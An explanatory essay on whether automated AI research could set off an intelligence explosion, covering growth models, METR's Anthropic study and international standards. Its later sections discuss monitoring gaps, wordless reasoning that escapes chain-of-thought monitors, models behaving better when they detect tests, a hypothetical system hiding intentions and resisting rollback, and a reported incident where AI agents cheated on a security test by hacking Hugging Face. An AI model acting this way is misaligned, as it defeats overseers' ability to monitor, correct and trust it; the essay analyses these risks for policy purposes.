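METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report with access to the unredacted version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. The public report put the acceleration below a factor of 2, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by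 then, but no available measurement is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

### Unreleased models

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the largest public piece of evidence for a faster pace. The 11-week study estimated that Anthropic's rate of progress had roughly doubled. METR found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

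The difference from the public trend comes mainly from unreleased models. The Indian Express reports that METR's data included three internal models, called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training finished between July and October. Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that one can argue from the released models alone that there was a single jump at Mythos Preview and no other change in the rate, but he thinks the internal models rule this out.

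They do make it much harder to defend, but a comparison like this is easy to get wrong. Companies usually release a model some time after training it. If the older models in a trend are dated by release and the newest by when training finished, the line will steepen at the end even if progress hasn't sped up. A three-month difference would make a year of progress appear to take nine months, an apparent speed-up of 1.33. Anyone repeating METR's calculation should date every model the same way.

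The 1.9 figure reflects all causes of the acceleration, not only agents. METR is confident that one possible cause, faster growth in training compute, did not occur. It thinks that AI probably accounts for a majority of the current acceleration, but that other causes played a large part in late 2025. If AI accounts for between half and all of the extra 0.9, its help alone would have raised the pace to between 1.45 and 1.9 times the earlier rate. The speedup compared with working entirely without AI could be larger, since Anthropic's staff were already using AI before October 2025. METR's staff disagreed about some of this. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepts many of the conclusions, wrote in a post that ETV Bharat reproduced that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the company's research.

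This is still better evidence than any count of code that agents have made research faster. METR used the company's internal data and, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, takes no payment for its evaluations, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate. However, the study covers only one company and mostly well-specified tasks, where agents and training methods have improved fastest.

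Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes AI progress as "drastically faster". That is a strong but fair description of a doubling at his own company, but not of progress in the best public models, which still fits Naam's straight line. The disagreement should be easier to settle once Anthropic releases the internal models or their successors. If they are as good as METR's data suggest, the public index should start rising by clearly more than 16 points a year. If it doesn't, either the gains on Anthropic's internal index did not carry over to other tests or the doubling did not last.

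## Could the speed-up feed on itself, and how soon?

Even if Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, as METR estimates, it could stay at that speed. For an intelligence explosion to happen, each improvement in AI has to speed up research enough to more than offset the added difficulty of finding the next one. A standard model from the economics of innovation reduces this to comparing two numbers, which several groups have tried to estimate.

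### When progress accelerates

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, Forethought, 2025) illustrates the idea with imaginary AI researchers who write papers. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. One AI researcher writes a paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, the four researchers need four and a half months. Each doubling then takes longer than the last, even though the number of researchers keeps growing.

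Now suppose each doubling requires only 1.5 times as many papers as the last. The doublings then take 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months, so progress accelerates. The tipping point is where each doubling requires exactly twice as many papers as the one before.

The general version needs a measure of software efficiency, *A*. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, suggest the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019. By that measure, efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. If *L* is the amount of research effort, then

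growth rate of *A* = constant × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*).

Here *λ* measures how much extra researchers help. It is usually below 1, because people who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The other number, *β*, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If the number of human researchers, *L*, is fixed, growth slows as *A* rises.

Full automation changes this. On fixed hardware, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so *L* is proportional to *A*. Putting *A* in place of *L* gives

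growth rate of *A* = constant × *A*^(*λ* − *β*).

Each doubling takes 2^(*β* − *λ*) times as long as the last, so growth speeds up only if *λ* is larger than *β*, that is, if *r* = *λ*/*β* is above 1.

With *λ* at 0.6 and *β* at 0.4, *r* is 1.5 and each doubling of software efficiency takes about 13% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes six months, the tenth takes less than two months, and the software becomes a thousand times as efficient in just under three years. If the values are swapped, *r* is 0.67 and each doubling takes about 15% more time than the last. Starting from the same six months, the tenth doubling then takes 21 months, and the thousandfold improvement takes ten years.

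Researchers can estimate *r* before anyone automates research, because it is also the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. But *r* alone doesn't determine how fast progress accelerates. With *λ* at 1.2 and *β* at 0.8, *r* is still 1.5, but each doubling takes 24% less time than the one before.

If *r* stayed above 1 forever, the doublings would become so short that efficiency would reach infinity in a finite time, about 46 months in the 1.5 example. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects this. *r* has to fall below 1 as software approaches its physical limits, so the distance to those limits matters. Eth and Davidson see no reason to expect them just above human level. Humans are probably only the first species clever enough to do science, not the cleverest possible. Training an AI system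 to match them will also probably take orders of magnitude more computation than a brain performs while growing up, which suggests that training could become much more efficient.

Progress can still be fast for a while when *r* is below 1. If *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month, the software improves about 30-fold in under a year before progress becomes much slower.

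### Estimates of *r*

To estimate *r*, researchers compare how fast software has improved with how fast the effort to improve it has grown. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson take a median improvement of 28% a year and growth of roughly 7% a year in the number of programmers, which makes *r* about 4, though they warn that this estimate is very rough. For narrower fields, they cite Epoch AI's central estimates, including 0.8 for computer chess, 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

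These estimates mostly leave out post-training and new abilities, so Eth and Davidson raised their own best guess to between 1 and 4. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because the data cover years when computing power grew quickly, which it wouldn't do if hardware stayed fixed. Each adjustment is a judgement that changes the answer by a factor of about two, so the final range depends as much on these judgements as on the data.

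Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, measured research effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models by the number of published papers. Their central estimates of *r* range from about 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% credible intervals (ranges with a 90% chance of containing the true value, if the model is right) are wide, and only the one for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, lies entirely above 1.

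Paper counts are a poor measure, as Ho and Whitfill point out. Language models rely on a technique called residual connections that owes a lot to computer vision, but the papers behind it don't count as language research. They therefore tried a different measure based on OpenAI's own inputs. Its spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency in the field tripled. Giving compute two-thirds of the weight, and using natural logarithms of these growth factors,

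*r* = 1.1 / (⅔ × 1.3 + ⅓ × 0.85) ≈ 0.96.

This estimate is just below the threshold. It excludes the research that OpenAI borrowed from outside, where effort probably grew more slowly, so the true value may be higher.

### Ten times faster in 17 months?

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) makes the most prominent argument that an explosion is possible. Its co-authors include the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They conclude that if AI research were fully automated and *r* stayed between 1.2 and 1.9, AI progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half, so that a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

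The range comes from Ho and Whitfill. Chan and colleagues average the estimates for the three fields, which gives *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01. Each doubling of efficiency then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. A tenfold acceleration takes about 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the total is

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

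The 17 months start when AI takes over all AI research, not today. The calculation also assumes that *r* doesn't fall, that neither compute nor data runs short, and that doubling efficiency has the same effect as doubling the number of researchers. The last assumption is doubtful because Ho and Whitfill measured how efficiently companies can train a model, whereas the number of AI researchers depends on how efficiently companies can run one.

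The value of *λ* is odd too. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, even though Chan and colleagues list duplicated effort among the things that slow research down. But this doesn't matter much, because with *λ* set to 1 and the same *r*, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months instead of 17. A lower *r* matters far more, since the acceleration would never come if *r* were below 1.

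The estimate is too cautious in assuming that the first doubling would take 4.5 months. That is today's pace, and full automation would add an enormous workforce at once. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate around 10 trillion tokens a day. An AI model uses about half a million tokens on a task that takes a researcher a day, so OpenAI's chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. This assumes that an AI system as good as an expert would need no more computing power than today's systems. Eth and Davidson warn that the first such systems might have to "think" for thousands of seconds to match one second of a human expert's thought, which would reduce the 20 million to a few thousand.

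The growth model is no help in estimating what a workforce that size would achieve. With *λ* at 1.40, it implies that a thousand times as many researchers would immediately make progress 16,000 times as fast. That is implausible, because experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The model was built for whole economies, where the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year. Ho and Whitfill think it may be badly wrong for a workforce that grows by orders of magnitude in a few years.

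### Ideas get harder to find

Diminishing returns are already in the model as *β*. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of easy, one-time gains that AI researchers have used up: removing duplicate text from training data, and finding the right balance between model size and the amount of data.

Some kinds of improvement run out much sooner than others, which a single value of *β* doesn't capture. Cunningham and colleagues note that if a kernel runs at half of a chip's maximum speed, research can at most double its speed. Gains are also limited when AI can improve only part of a process. If two steps each use half of the compute and AI reduces one step's use to almost nothing, total compute falls by almost half and then stops falling. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt". Such a spurt seems likely in work like AlphaEvolve's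 kernel improvements.

Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. AI research can partly avoid this, because agents can generate their own attempts and learn from the results. In biology, the results often come from slow and expensive laboratory work. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think AI is more likely to accelerate first in areas like software and mathematics than in all areas at once.

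### Experiments need compute

An AI workforce of any size still has to test its ideas, and every test uses chips. According to one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

Ho and Whitfill calculate that *r* could fall by two-thirds if the number of chips stays fixed. They use a formula in which research input is compute^⅔ × labour^⅓. When only labour grows, doubling it multiplies research input by 2^⅓, or about 1.26. Their estimates of *r* would fall from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6, which is too low to sustain an explosion.

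That result depends on how well labour can replace compute, which researchers have struggled to measure. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, got opposite answers from two versions of the same analysis. In the baseline version, labour and compute are strong substitutes, so AI researchers could keep accelerating progress with the chips they have. The other version accounts for the growing size of experiments on frontier models, and its elasticity of substitution is about zero, so extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra compute.

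Suppose, for example, that a company's compute grows tenfold, but experiments on its largest models also come to need ten times as much compute. The company can run ten times as many small experiments as before, but no more full-scale ones. The extra compute therefore helps only if small experiments are good enough.

Tom Davidson considers an intermediate case in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* He uses the formula given earlier, but replaces code and human effort with research labour and compute, and sets *ρ* to −0.2, an elasticity of 0.83. An unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would then make software progress about 30 times as fast (exactly 2⁵, or 32, with equal weights). Progress would stop accelerating at that limit, but a year's progress at the original pace would take only about 12 days.

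Eth and Davidson give several reasons to think that AI researchers could keep making progress on fixed hardware. More efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs. Small experiments can also provide evidence about large models, since OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. AI researchers could also plan experiments more carefully and stop them as soon as the result is clear, or concentrate on methods that need little compute, such as better prompts.

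The argument that better algorithms will allow more experiments is weaker than it sounds. They reduce the compute each experiment needs, but they reduce the compute needed to train the next frontier model to the same degree, so companies can train a more capable one with the same chips. Chan and colleagues note that if a useful experiment has to use a fixed fraction of the compute for a frontier training run, greater efficiency doesn't allow more experiments. The other arguments don't have this problem, but they all depend on experiments that are small or use little compute being good enough.

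Estimates of *r* based on past progress may be too high for a period of fixed hardware, because some of what looks like software progress may have depended on growing computing power. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains at high compute but fairly small ones at low compute. On the other hand, researchers may have found so many methods that work best at large scale simply because companies kept building larger models.

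More analysis of the same data probably won't settle this. Ho and Whitfill suggest randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and comparing what they discover. They also suggest testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones, although only a few organisations could afford the largest tests.

### Tasks that resist automation

The derivation of *r* starts from full automation, but a few tasks that AI can't do might hold back everything else. Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, published a model in October 2026 in which AI never quite automates all of research. If AI can do a share *α* of the tasks, then even with unlimited AI labour, research can go at most

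(1 / (1 − *α*))^(1 / (1 − *σ*))

times as fast as people could manage alone. Here *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. At zero, this is the limit from Amdahl's law, so automating half of the work can at most double the pace. Tadepalli uses a value of 0.61, which means that more output on automated tasks can partly make up for a shortage elsewhere. Automating half of the tasks then allows research to go up to 6 times as fast, and automating 90% allows 366 times.

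Those are ceilings, and reaching them takes a lot of AI labour. If AI learns new tasks but doesn't get cheaper to run, the company has to spread the same chips over more work. If it only gets cheaper to run, the tasks left to people become the bottleneck. An explosion needs both kinds of progress to be fast enough. Tadepalli defines a return for each, and the threshold is 1, as it is for *r*.

He estimates the returns to capability at 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22), using METR's time horizons to judge how quickly AI is learning new tasks. He estimates the returns to efficiency at only 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). He ran the model many times, drawing each input from its range of uncertainty, and 49% of the runs led to an explosion.

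By these estimates, hard-to-automate tasks are less of an obstacle than the cost of running AI researchers. This result depends a lot on *σ*, but perhaps less than one would expect. If *σ* were 0.25, as Demirer and colleagues estimated for AI and human effort in software development, and nothing else changed, the returns to capability would fall to about 1.8, still well above the returns to efficiency.

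The rate of efficiency progress matters much more. An explosion never happened in the fifth of runs with the slowest progress, but it happened in 85% of runs in the fastest fifth. Existing estimates of this rate differ by a factor of ten, so the 49% mostly reflects uncertainty about the rate. Tadepalli also leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments or training, so the 49% is better read as the chance of an explosion if compute isn't a constraint.

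### How long each generation takes

Training a frontier model can also take three months or more, and the model can't help design its successor until it exists.

Ord argues that the usual growth model ignores the generation time, which is the time for one trip around the loop. If each generation takes three months and squares the previous level of capability, capability goes from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 in a year. That is faster than exponential growth, but capability is still finite on every date. It can rise towards infinity by a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Ord thinks faster-than-exponential progress will, in all likelihood, end when companies can't shorten the loop any further.

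This rules out the most extreme outcome the equations allow, but the example shows how fast progress could still be. It also makes training time worth tracking. Eth and Davidson expect companies to shorten it if progress accelerates, since a model that takes months to train would be out of date by the time it was finished. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a company could cut training time to a third and still use ten times as much effective compute in each run. It could also keep improving the same model through post-training, although nobody knows how much improvement that can produce.

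### Is the loop strong enough today?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to judge whether AI is already contributing enough for progress to sustain its own acceleration. Their condition is a product of three numbers:

return to research × research effort gained per unit of capability × capability gained per unit of efficiency > 1.

They set the return to research at 1, because software efficiency and the resources used to improve it both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Past data suggest 6.5 for the last number, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The loop sustains itself if those 4.5 points at least double research effort, which requires effort to grow at a continuous rate of about 15% per point.

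The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI sped up engineers at all. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger.

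They consider the fourfold estimate very likely too high, which strengthens their conclusion. But the 9% gain per point is an average over about a year and a half, and the latest models may have added more than that. If the first eight points raised productivity by only 10%, the last eight must have raised it about 3.6-fold. That is slightly faster than a doubling every 4.5 points, which would already be enough for the speed-up to feed on itself.

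The threshold is no more certain. It depends on how fast software efficiency grows, for which Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates. One of them is tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would roughly double the return to research and lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% that the staff estimate implies. Growth of 2.5-fold a year would raise the threshold to 18%. These figures assume that research resources still triple each year, but those may be growing faster too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

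The calculation is reasonable evidence that the loop wasn't sustaining itself for most of the period since early 2025, but much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. Like Tadepalli's calculation, it depends heavily on the rate of efficiency progress, which AI companies can measure better than outsiders can.

### How soon?

People who give dates for automated AI research are often forecasting different things.

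| Source | Made or stated | What would happen | By | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on a METR panel | August 2025 | Effective compute grows three times as fast | 2029 | 20% |
| Superforecasters on the same panel | August 2025 | The same | 2029 | 8% |
| Jack Clark | May 2026 | An AI system could build its own successor without people | End of 2028 | 60% |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | The company has an automated AI researcher | March 2028 | None (a target) |
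| Chan and colleagues | September 2026 | AI can do research projects that take people months | Mid-2028 | None (an extrapolation) |

OpenAI's date is a goal rather than a forecast. Clark's forecast, which Cunningham and colleagues quote, is about what a system could do. It could come true even if *r* is below 1. AI would then build its own successors, but progress would still slow down.

Chan and colleagues extend the trend in METR's time horizons and call the result tentative. Even without assuming the fastest version of the trend, a 50% time horizon that starts at 16 hours in April 2026 and doubles every 131 days would reach about 1,200 hours, or seven months of full-time work, by July 2028. But METR can only score certain kinds of task, and AI agents might still be unable to do research that depends on choosing the right question.

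Only the METR panel forecast the pace of progress itself. Effective compute combines the growth in computing power with the growth in software efficiency. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that software accounts for half of recent progress. If so, and if computing power keeps growing as before, software would have to improve five times as fast to triple the growth rate of effective compute. The superforecasters (people with an unusually good record in forecasting contests) gave this tripling less than half the probability that the experts did. Both groups answered before almost all of the evidence from 2026 came out, including METR's study of Anthropic, so their forecasts are out of date.

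Multiplying Clark's 60% by Tadepalli's 49% would give a nearly meaningless 29% chance of an explosion soon after 2028. Tadepalli's model doesn't require a system that can build its own successor, and his percentage has no date and leaves out the compute bottleneck. The two probabilities also aren't independent, since rapid progress would make both outcomes more likely.

People could also deliberately slow the acceleration. Eth and Davidson set this possibility aside in their main analysis, but Cunningham and colleagues think political and social barriers could stop an acceleration even if it is technically plausible. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Such cancellations would matter most if experiments need ever more compute, and would do little to prevent an explosion if the chips that companies already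 have are enough.

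## What is the case for international standards?

Nobody knows yet whether AI progress will become self-reinforcing. Supporters of international standards think governments and companies should prepare anyway. They argue that automated AI research carries dangers that human research doesn't, and that no company or country can deal with those dangers alone. Someone could accept the first claim and still prefer that each country regulate its own laboratories, so the two claims need separate support.

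### Why automated research could be more dangerous

Faster AI research could bring some risks sooner than society can adapt to them. Chan and colleagues give cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, AI-enabled pandemics and large-scale job losses as examples. Suppose a hospital needs six months to replace a vulnerable piece of software. If AI research went ten times as fast as it does today, the models available to attackers would improve in those six months as much as they now would in five years. Defenders would have better models too, and could find flaws and write repairs sooner. But the hospital would still have to test and install the repairs, which faster AI research does little to speed up.

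Faster research would also make a small lead matter more. If a leader and a rival both follow the accelerating path Chan and colleagues calculate, with the rival three months behind, the leader's software is about 1.6 times as efficient as the rival's at the start. Once progress is ten times as fast, the same three-month lead makes it about 14 times as efficient. These figures leave out leaks, copied ideas and stolen models, which would all help the rival catch up. Chan and colleagues warn that even the prospect of a decisive lead could provoke international conflict, and that an actual one could weaken the checks between states, companies and branches of government.

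Both of these dangers depend on an acceleration that may never come, but the research is already hard to check because companies run more agents than their staff can watch.

In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) estimates how far people would fall behind in reading what AI agents produce. He imagines 10,000 agents that each produce 1,000 tokens a second, or about a trillion tokens a day altogether. A thousand people reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week can read about 100 million words a day, averaged over the week. The agents would produce roughly 10,000 times as much. If computing capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year and companies run correspondingly more agents, that ratio would reach a million after four years.

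A thousand tokens a second is a high estimate of an agent's speed. But even at 50 tokens a second, the agents would write several hundred times more than the thousand readers could get through, and few companies would employ that many people to read logs full-time.

Reviewers could find common faults in agents without reading every session, by sampling them as auditors sample company accounts. If a fault turns up in 1% of sessions, someone who reads 300 random sessions has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. But sampling is almost useless for rare events. If reviewers read one session in 10,000, they have a one-in-10,000 chance of finding a single act of sabotage.

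Companies therefore use AI monitors to choose what people should look at. Anthropic, for example, uses them to select the 50 or so transcripts a week that a person reads. Some monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Lermen points out that models don't always write down the reasoning they use, and that some researchers are developing models that reason without words. An automated researcher trying to make models more efficient might adopt wordless reasoning, which would make its successors harder to monitor. He adds that people tend to stop double-checking a machine after it has been right a few times, a pattern familiar from older kinds of automation.

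Agents can also pass their faults on to later models. In one of the experiments by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of a more capable model. A bias in such data could end up in the new model, which might then write the training data for the next one. Adding more AI reviewers may help less than expected. Three independent reviewers who each miss 10% of faults will together miss one in a thousand, but three copies of the same model may all miss the same 10%.

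An attacker could plant a fault like this. Sarma and colleagues note that research agents have insider-level access to a laboratory's most sensitive code, data and models, so someone who compromised one agent could subtly influence future systems. They consider this a security problem already, whatever happens to the pace of research. Some remedies are already used with human staff, such as giving each agent only the files it needs. That is harder when an agent's job is to improve a whole training pipeline, because the agent needs access to most of the pipeline.

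Lermen's most serious concern is a failure that nobody can reverse. Today, a company with a badly behaved model can go back to the previous version, retrain the model or pause its work. A system far more capable than people might hide its intentions and resist all three. This concern is much more speculative than the rest of the argument, since it requires both a strongly superhuman system and a serious fault that its developers missed.

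### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a site where AI developers store and share code, detected and contained an intrusion into its systems by an autonomous AI agent system. Hugging Face didn't know which model powered the agent system. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the system carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, and Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

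The following week, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had been testing them with reduced refusals, meaning they were less likely than usual to turn down requests for help with hacking. According to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an incident record with an AI-generated summary, the models were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test and took no customer data.

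The most worrying part is that OpenAI seems to have learned about the attack from the victim. Linch, in *Unreleased OpenAI Models Autonomously Hack HuggingFace*, infers that the company didn't know what its models had done until Hugging Face had told the public and law enforcement. Der Spiegel (2026) reports that several days passed before anyone discovered the incident. Linch suspects that there may have been other serious incidents of this kind that the public doesn't know about, which is plausible but hard for an outsider to check.

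This was the oversight problem on a small scale. At ten seconds each, one person would need 47 hours to read 17,000 events, about the length of the weekend. The attack also involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released, so a rule that applies only after release would not have covered it. Linch argues for much stronger safeguards on models that companies use internally.

The incident is weaker evidence about RSI. The agents were taking a security test rather than designing a successor, and OpenAI had deliberately made them more willing to hack. Hugging Face also caught the intruder with its own defences, which is somewhat reassuring. According to Mint, OpenAI said the incident was "not a direct result of RSI" but was a preview of risks that could become much more severe. The comparison with RSI is fair when it comes to oversight, because research agents also act faster than people can follow,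 and they have legitimate access to systems that a model in a test is supposed to stay out of.

### Why not leave it to each country?

OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (21 September 2026) calls on the United States to lead an international effort to develop technical standards for frontier AI, including RSI. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, the company's three reasons are fragmented national rules, collective-action problems and uneven technical capacity.

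Fragmented rules make risks hard to compare. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* describes OpenAI's concern that countries will use different evaluations, reporting requirements and definitions of an incident. Suppose two countries both demand extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 24 hours. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol could be 11 hours or 71, depending on how METR treated cheating. The model could therefore need the safeguards in one country but not the other, even though both have the same rule. They might also disagree about whether the Hugging Face break-in was an incident, if one counts any break-in and the other counts only those in which customers lose data.

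Some variety in tests is useful, though. If every country used the same test, developers could train for it, and any danger it missed would go unnoticed everywhere. Shared definitions and scoring rules would solve most of the comparison problem without requiring identical tests.

Only a few countries have frontier developers or enough people who know how to evaluate their models. Other countries could still suffer an AI-enabled attack on their power grids, but they would have to take a foreign company's word for how dangerous the model is. With an agreed standard, they could understand and use another country's test results. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026), OpenAI thinks these problems affect both open and closed models. Anyone can download an open model's parameters, so one country's decision to allow its release affects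 all the others.

### When does it pay to slow down?

A simple example of the collective-action problem has two developers who must each decide whether to slow down until their safeguards catch up. In this table, the first number shows how good the outcome is for developer A and the second shows the same for developer B. The numbers are invented.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
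| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B slows down, A gets 4 by slowing down too and 3 by racing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by slowing down. B faces the same payoffs. Both developers would rather slow down together than race, but if they are already racing, either would do worse by slowing down alone.

A has to guess what B will do. If *p* is the probability that B slows down, then on average slowing down is worth 4*p* to A and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so slowing down is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. This condition is harder to meet when there are more developers. Suppose A has four rivals, each has an independent 90% chance of slowing down, and a single racer is enough to remove the benefit to A of slowing down. The chance that all four slow down is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, just below the two-thirds A needs.

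Shared measurements could help even without penalties. If A can tell quickly that B is racing, it can start racing again before it has lost much ground. If this raises A's payoff for slowing down alone from 0 to 1, A needs to be only 50% confident that B will slow down too.

All of this depends on the payoff of 3 for racing while the other developer slows down. If that payoff were 5, each developer would do better by racing, no matter what the other did. That would be a prisoner's dilemma, which better measurements wouldn't solve. Something would have to make racing less attractive, such as a fine or losing access to chips.

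The dangers of automated research affect which of these situations developers are in. Racing while others hold back is more attractive if a small lead can become decisive, and less attractive if racing is likely to end with nobody in control. A government that believes a small lead can become decisive, but doesn't believe racing is likely to end in loss of control, has no reason to slow down even if its rival does.

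*OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI's assurance that its standards would not be licences or approval requirements, and that national governments would decide whether to adopt them. Such standards could work in the situation in the table, where developers mainly need reassurance about each other, but they would do little in a prisoner's dilemma unless governments made them binding.

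OpenAI has argued that a developer who holds back alone can fall behind, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post. The company has nevertheless paused some of its own work, which suggests that developers will sometimes accept that risk without any assurance that their rivals will hold back too.

### Is it too early?

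The evidence for an intelligence explosion is still thin. Diario TI's *Un informe analiza los riesgos de que la IA acelere* reports that Chan and colleagues call the evidence in their paper preliminary, mixed and sometimes indirect. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, Dean Ball wrote that automation might just speed up the familiar kind of AI progress, which might matter less than many people in the industry believe. He still urged policymakers to pay close attention.

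For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers. According to Lermen's summary, 20 of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, but they disagreed about when it would happen.

Chan and colleagues reply that the window for action may close once an explosion begins. That argument alone would justify almost any policy, including bad ones. It is much more convincing as a case for modest steps that would improve the evidence, such as agreeing on how to measure research automation. Pouget and Dennis (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, draw a similar lesson from climate change, where a shared scientific understanding was an important first step towards collective action.

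Experts may be able to agree on such a picture. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) describes a two-day workshop at which 20 participants from academia, industry, civil society and government, in several jurisdictions, reached general agreement on how the risks of automated AI research could arise. Twenty invited participants can agree more easily than governments can.

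Moving early could also mean standardising the wrong thing. A standard written in 2025 might well have required companies to report the share of their code that AI writes, a measure that turned out to be a poor guide to the speed of research. Any early standard should therefore be easy to revise, but formal standards bodies tend to work slowly.

Researchers at Brookings, an American think tank, have a broader objection. They think it is too early to consolidate international AI governance, and that today's decentralised efforts better suit a complex and unfamiliar problem. They had in mind proposals such as one that OpenAI's leaders once supported, for a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The objection is weaker against shared technical standards. OpenAI now compares its plan to aviation and financial stability, where, as Constantin explains, countries share standards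 without giving up national authority.

### What would a slowdown cost?

Rules that slow automated research would also delay its benefits. OpenAI expects such research to make advanced AI cheaper and to help protect critical infrastructure, InfoCom reports. Anthropic believes that AI that can build itself could bring enormous good in science and healthcare. OpenAI also expects progress in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Fortune (2026) notes that some people hope recursive self-improvement will produce a breakthrough in AI safety. If they are right, a slowdown could postpone research that would make faster progress safe.

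Lermen doubts that safety research would keep up. A program can score code and mathematics, but a model's honesty and willingness to accept correction are much harder to score. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the model mentioned being tested in about 1% of transcripts, but measurements of its internal activity suggested that it recognised the test in 29%.

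The evidence from 2026 is more encouraging than Lermen's argument implies. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's agents made progress on every fault they worked on. In the one week for which Anthropic disclosed figures, safety work got a larger share of the compute for AI-driven research than of the total. However, neither result covers faults that nobody knows how to test for, which are the harder part of the problem.

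A standard could exempt safety research from any slowdown. That would preserve some of the benefits, but safety and capabilities research use the same chips and agents and many of the same methods, so companies could easily abuse the exemption.

### Who would gain from the rules?

Common rules could protect the large companies that help write them from smaller competitors. A $10 million compliance cost would be 0.1% of a $10 billion research budget but 10% of a $100 million one.

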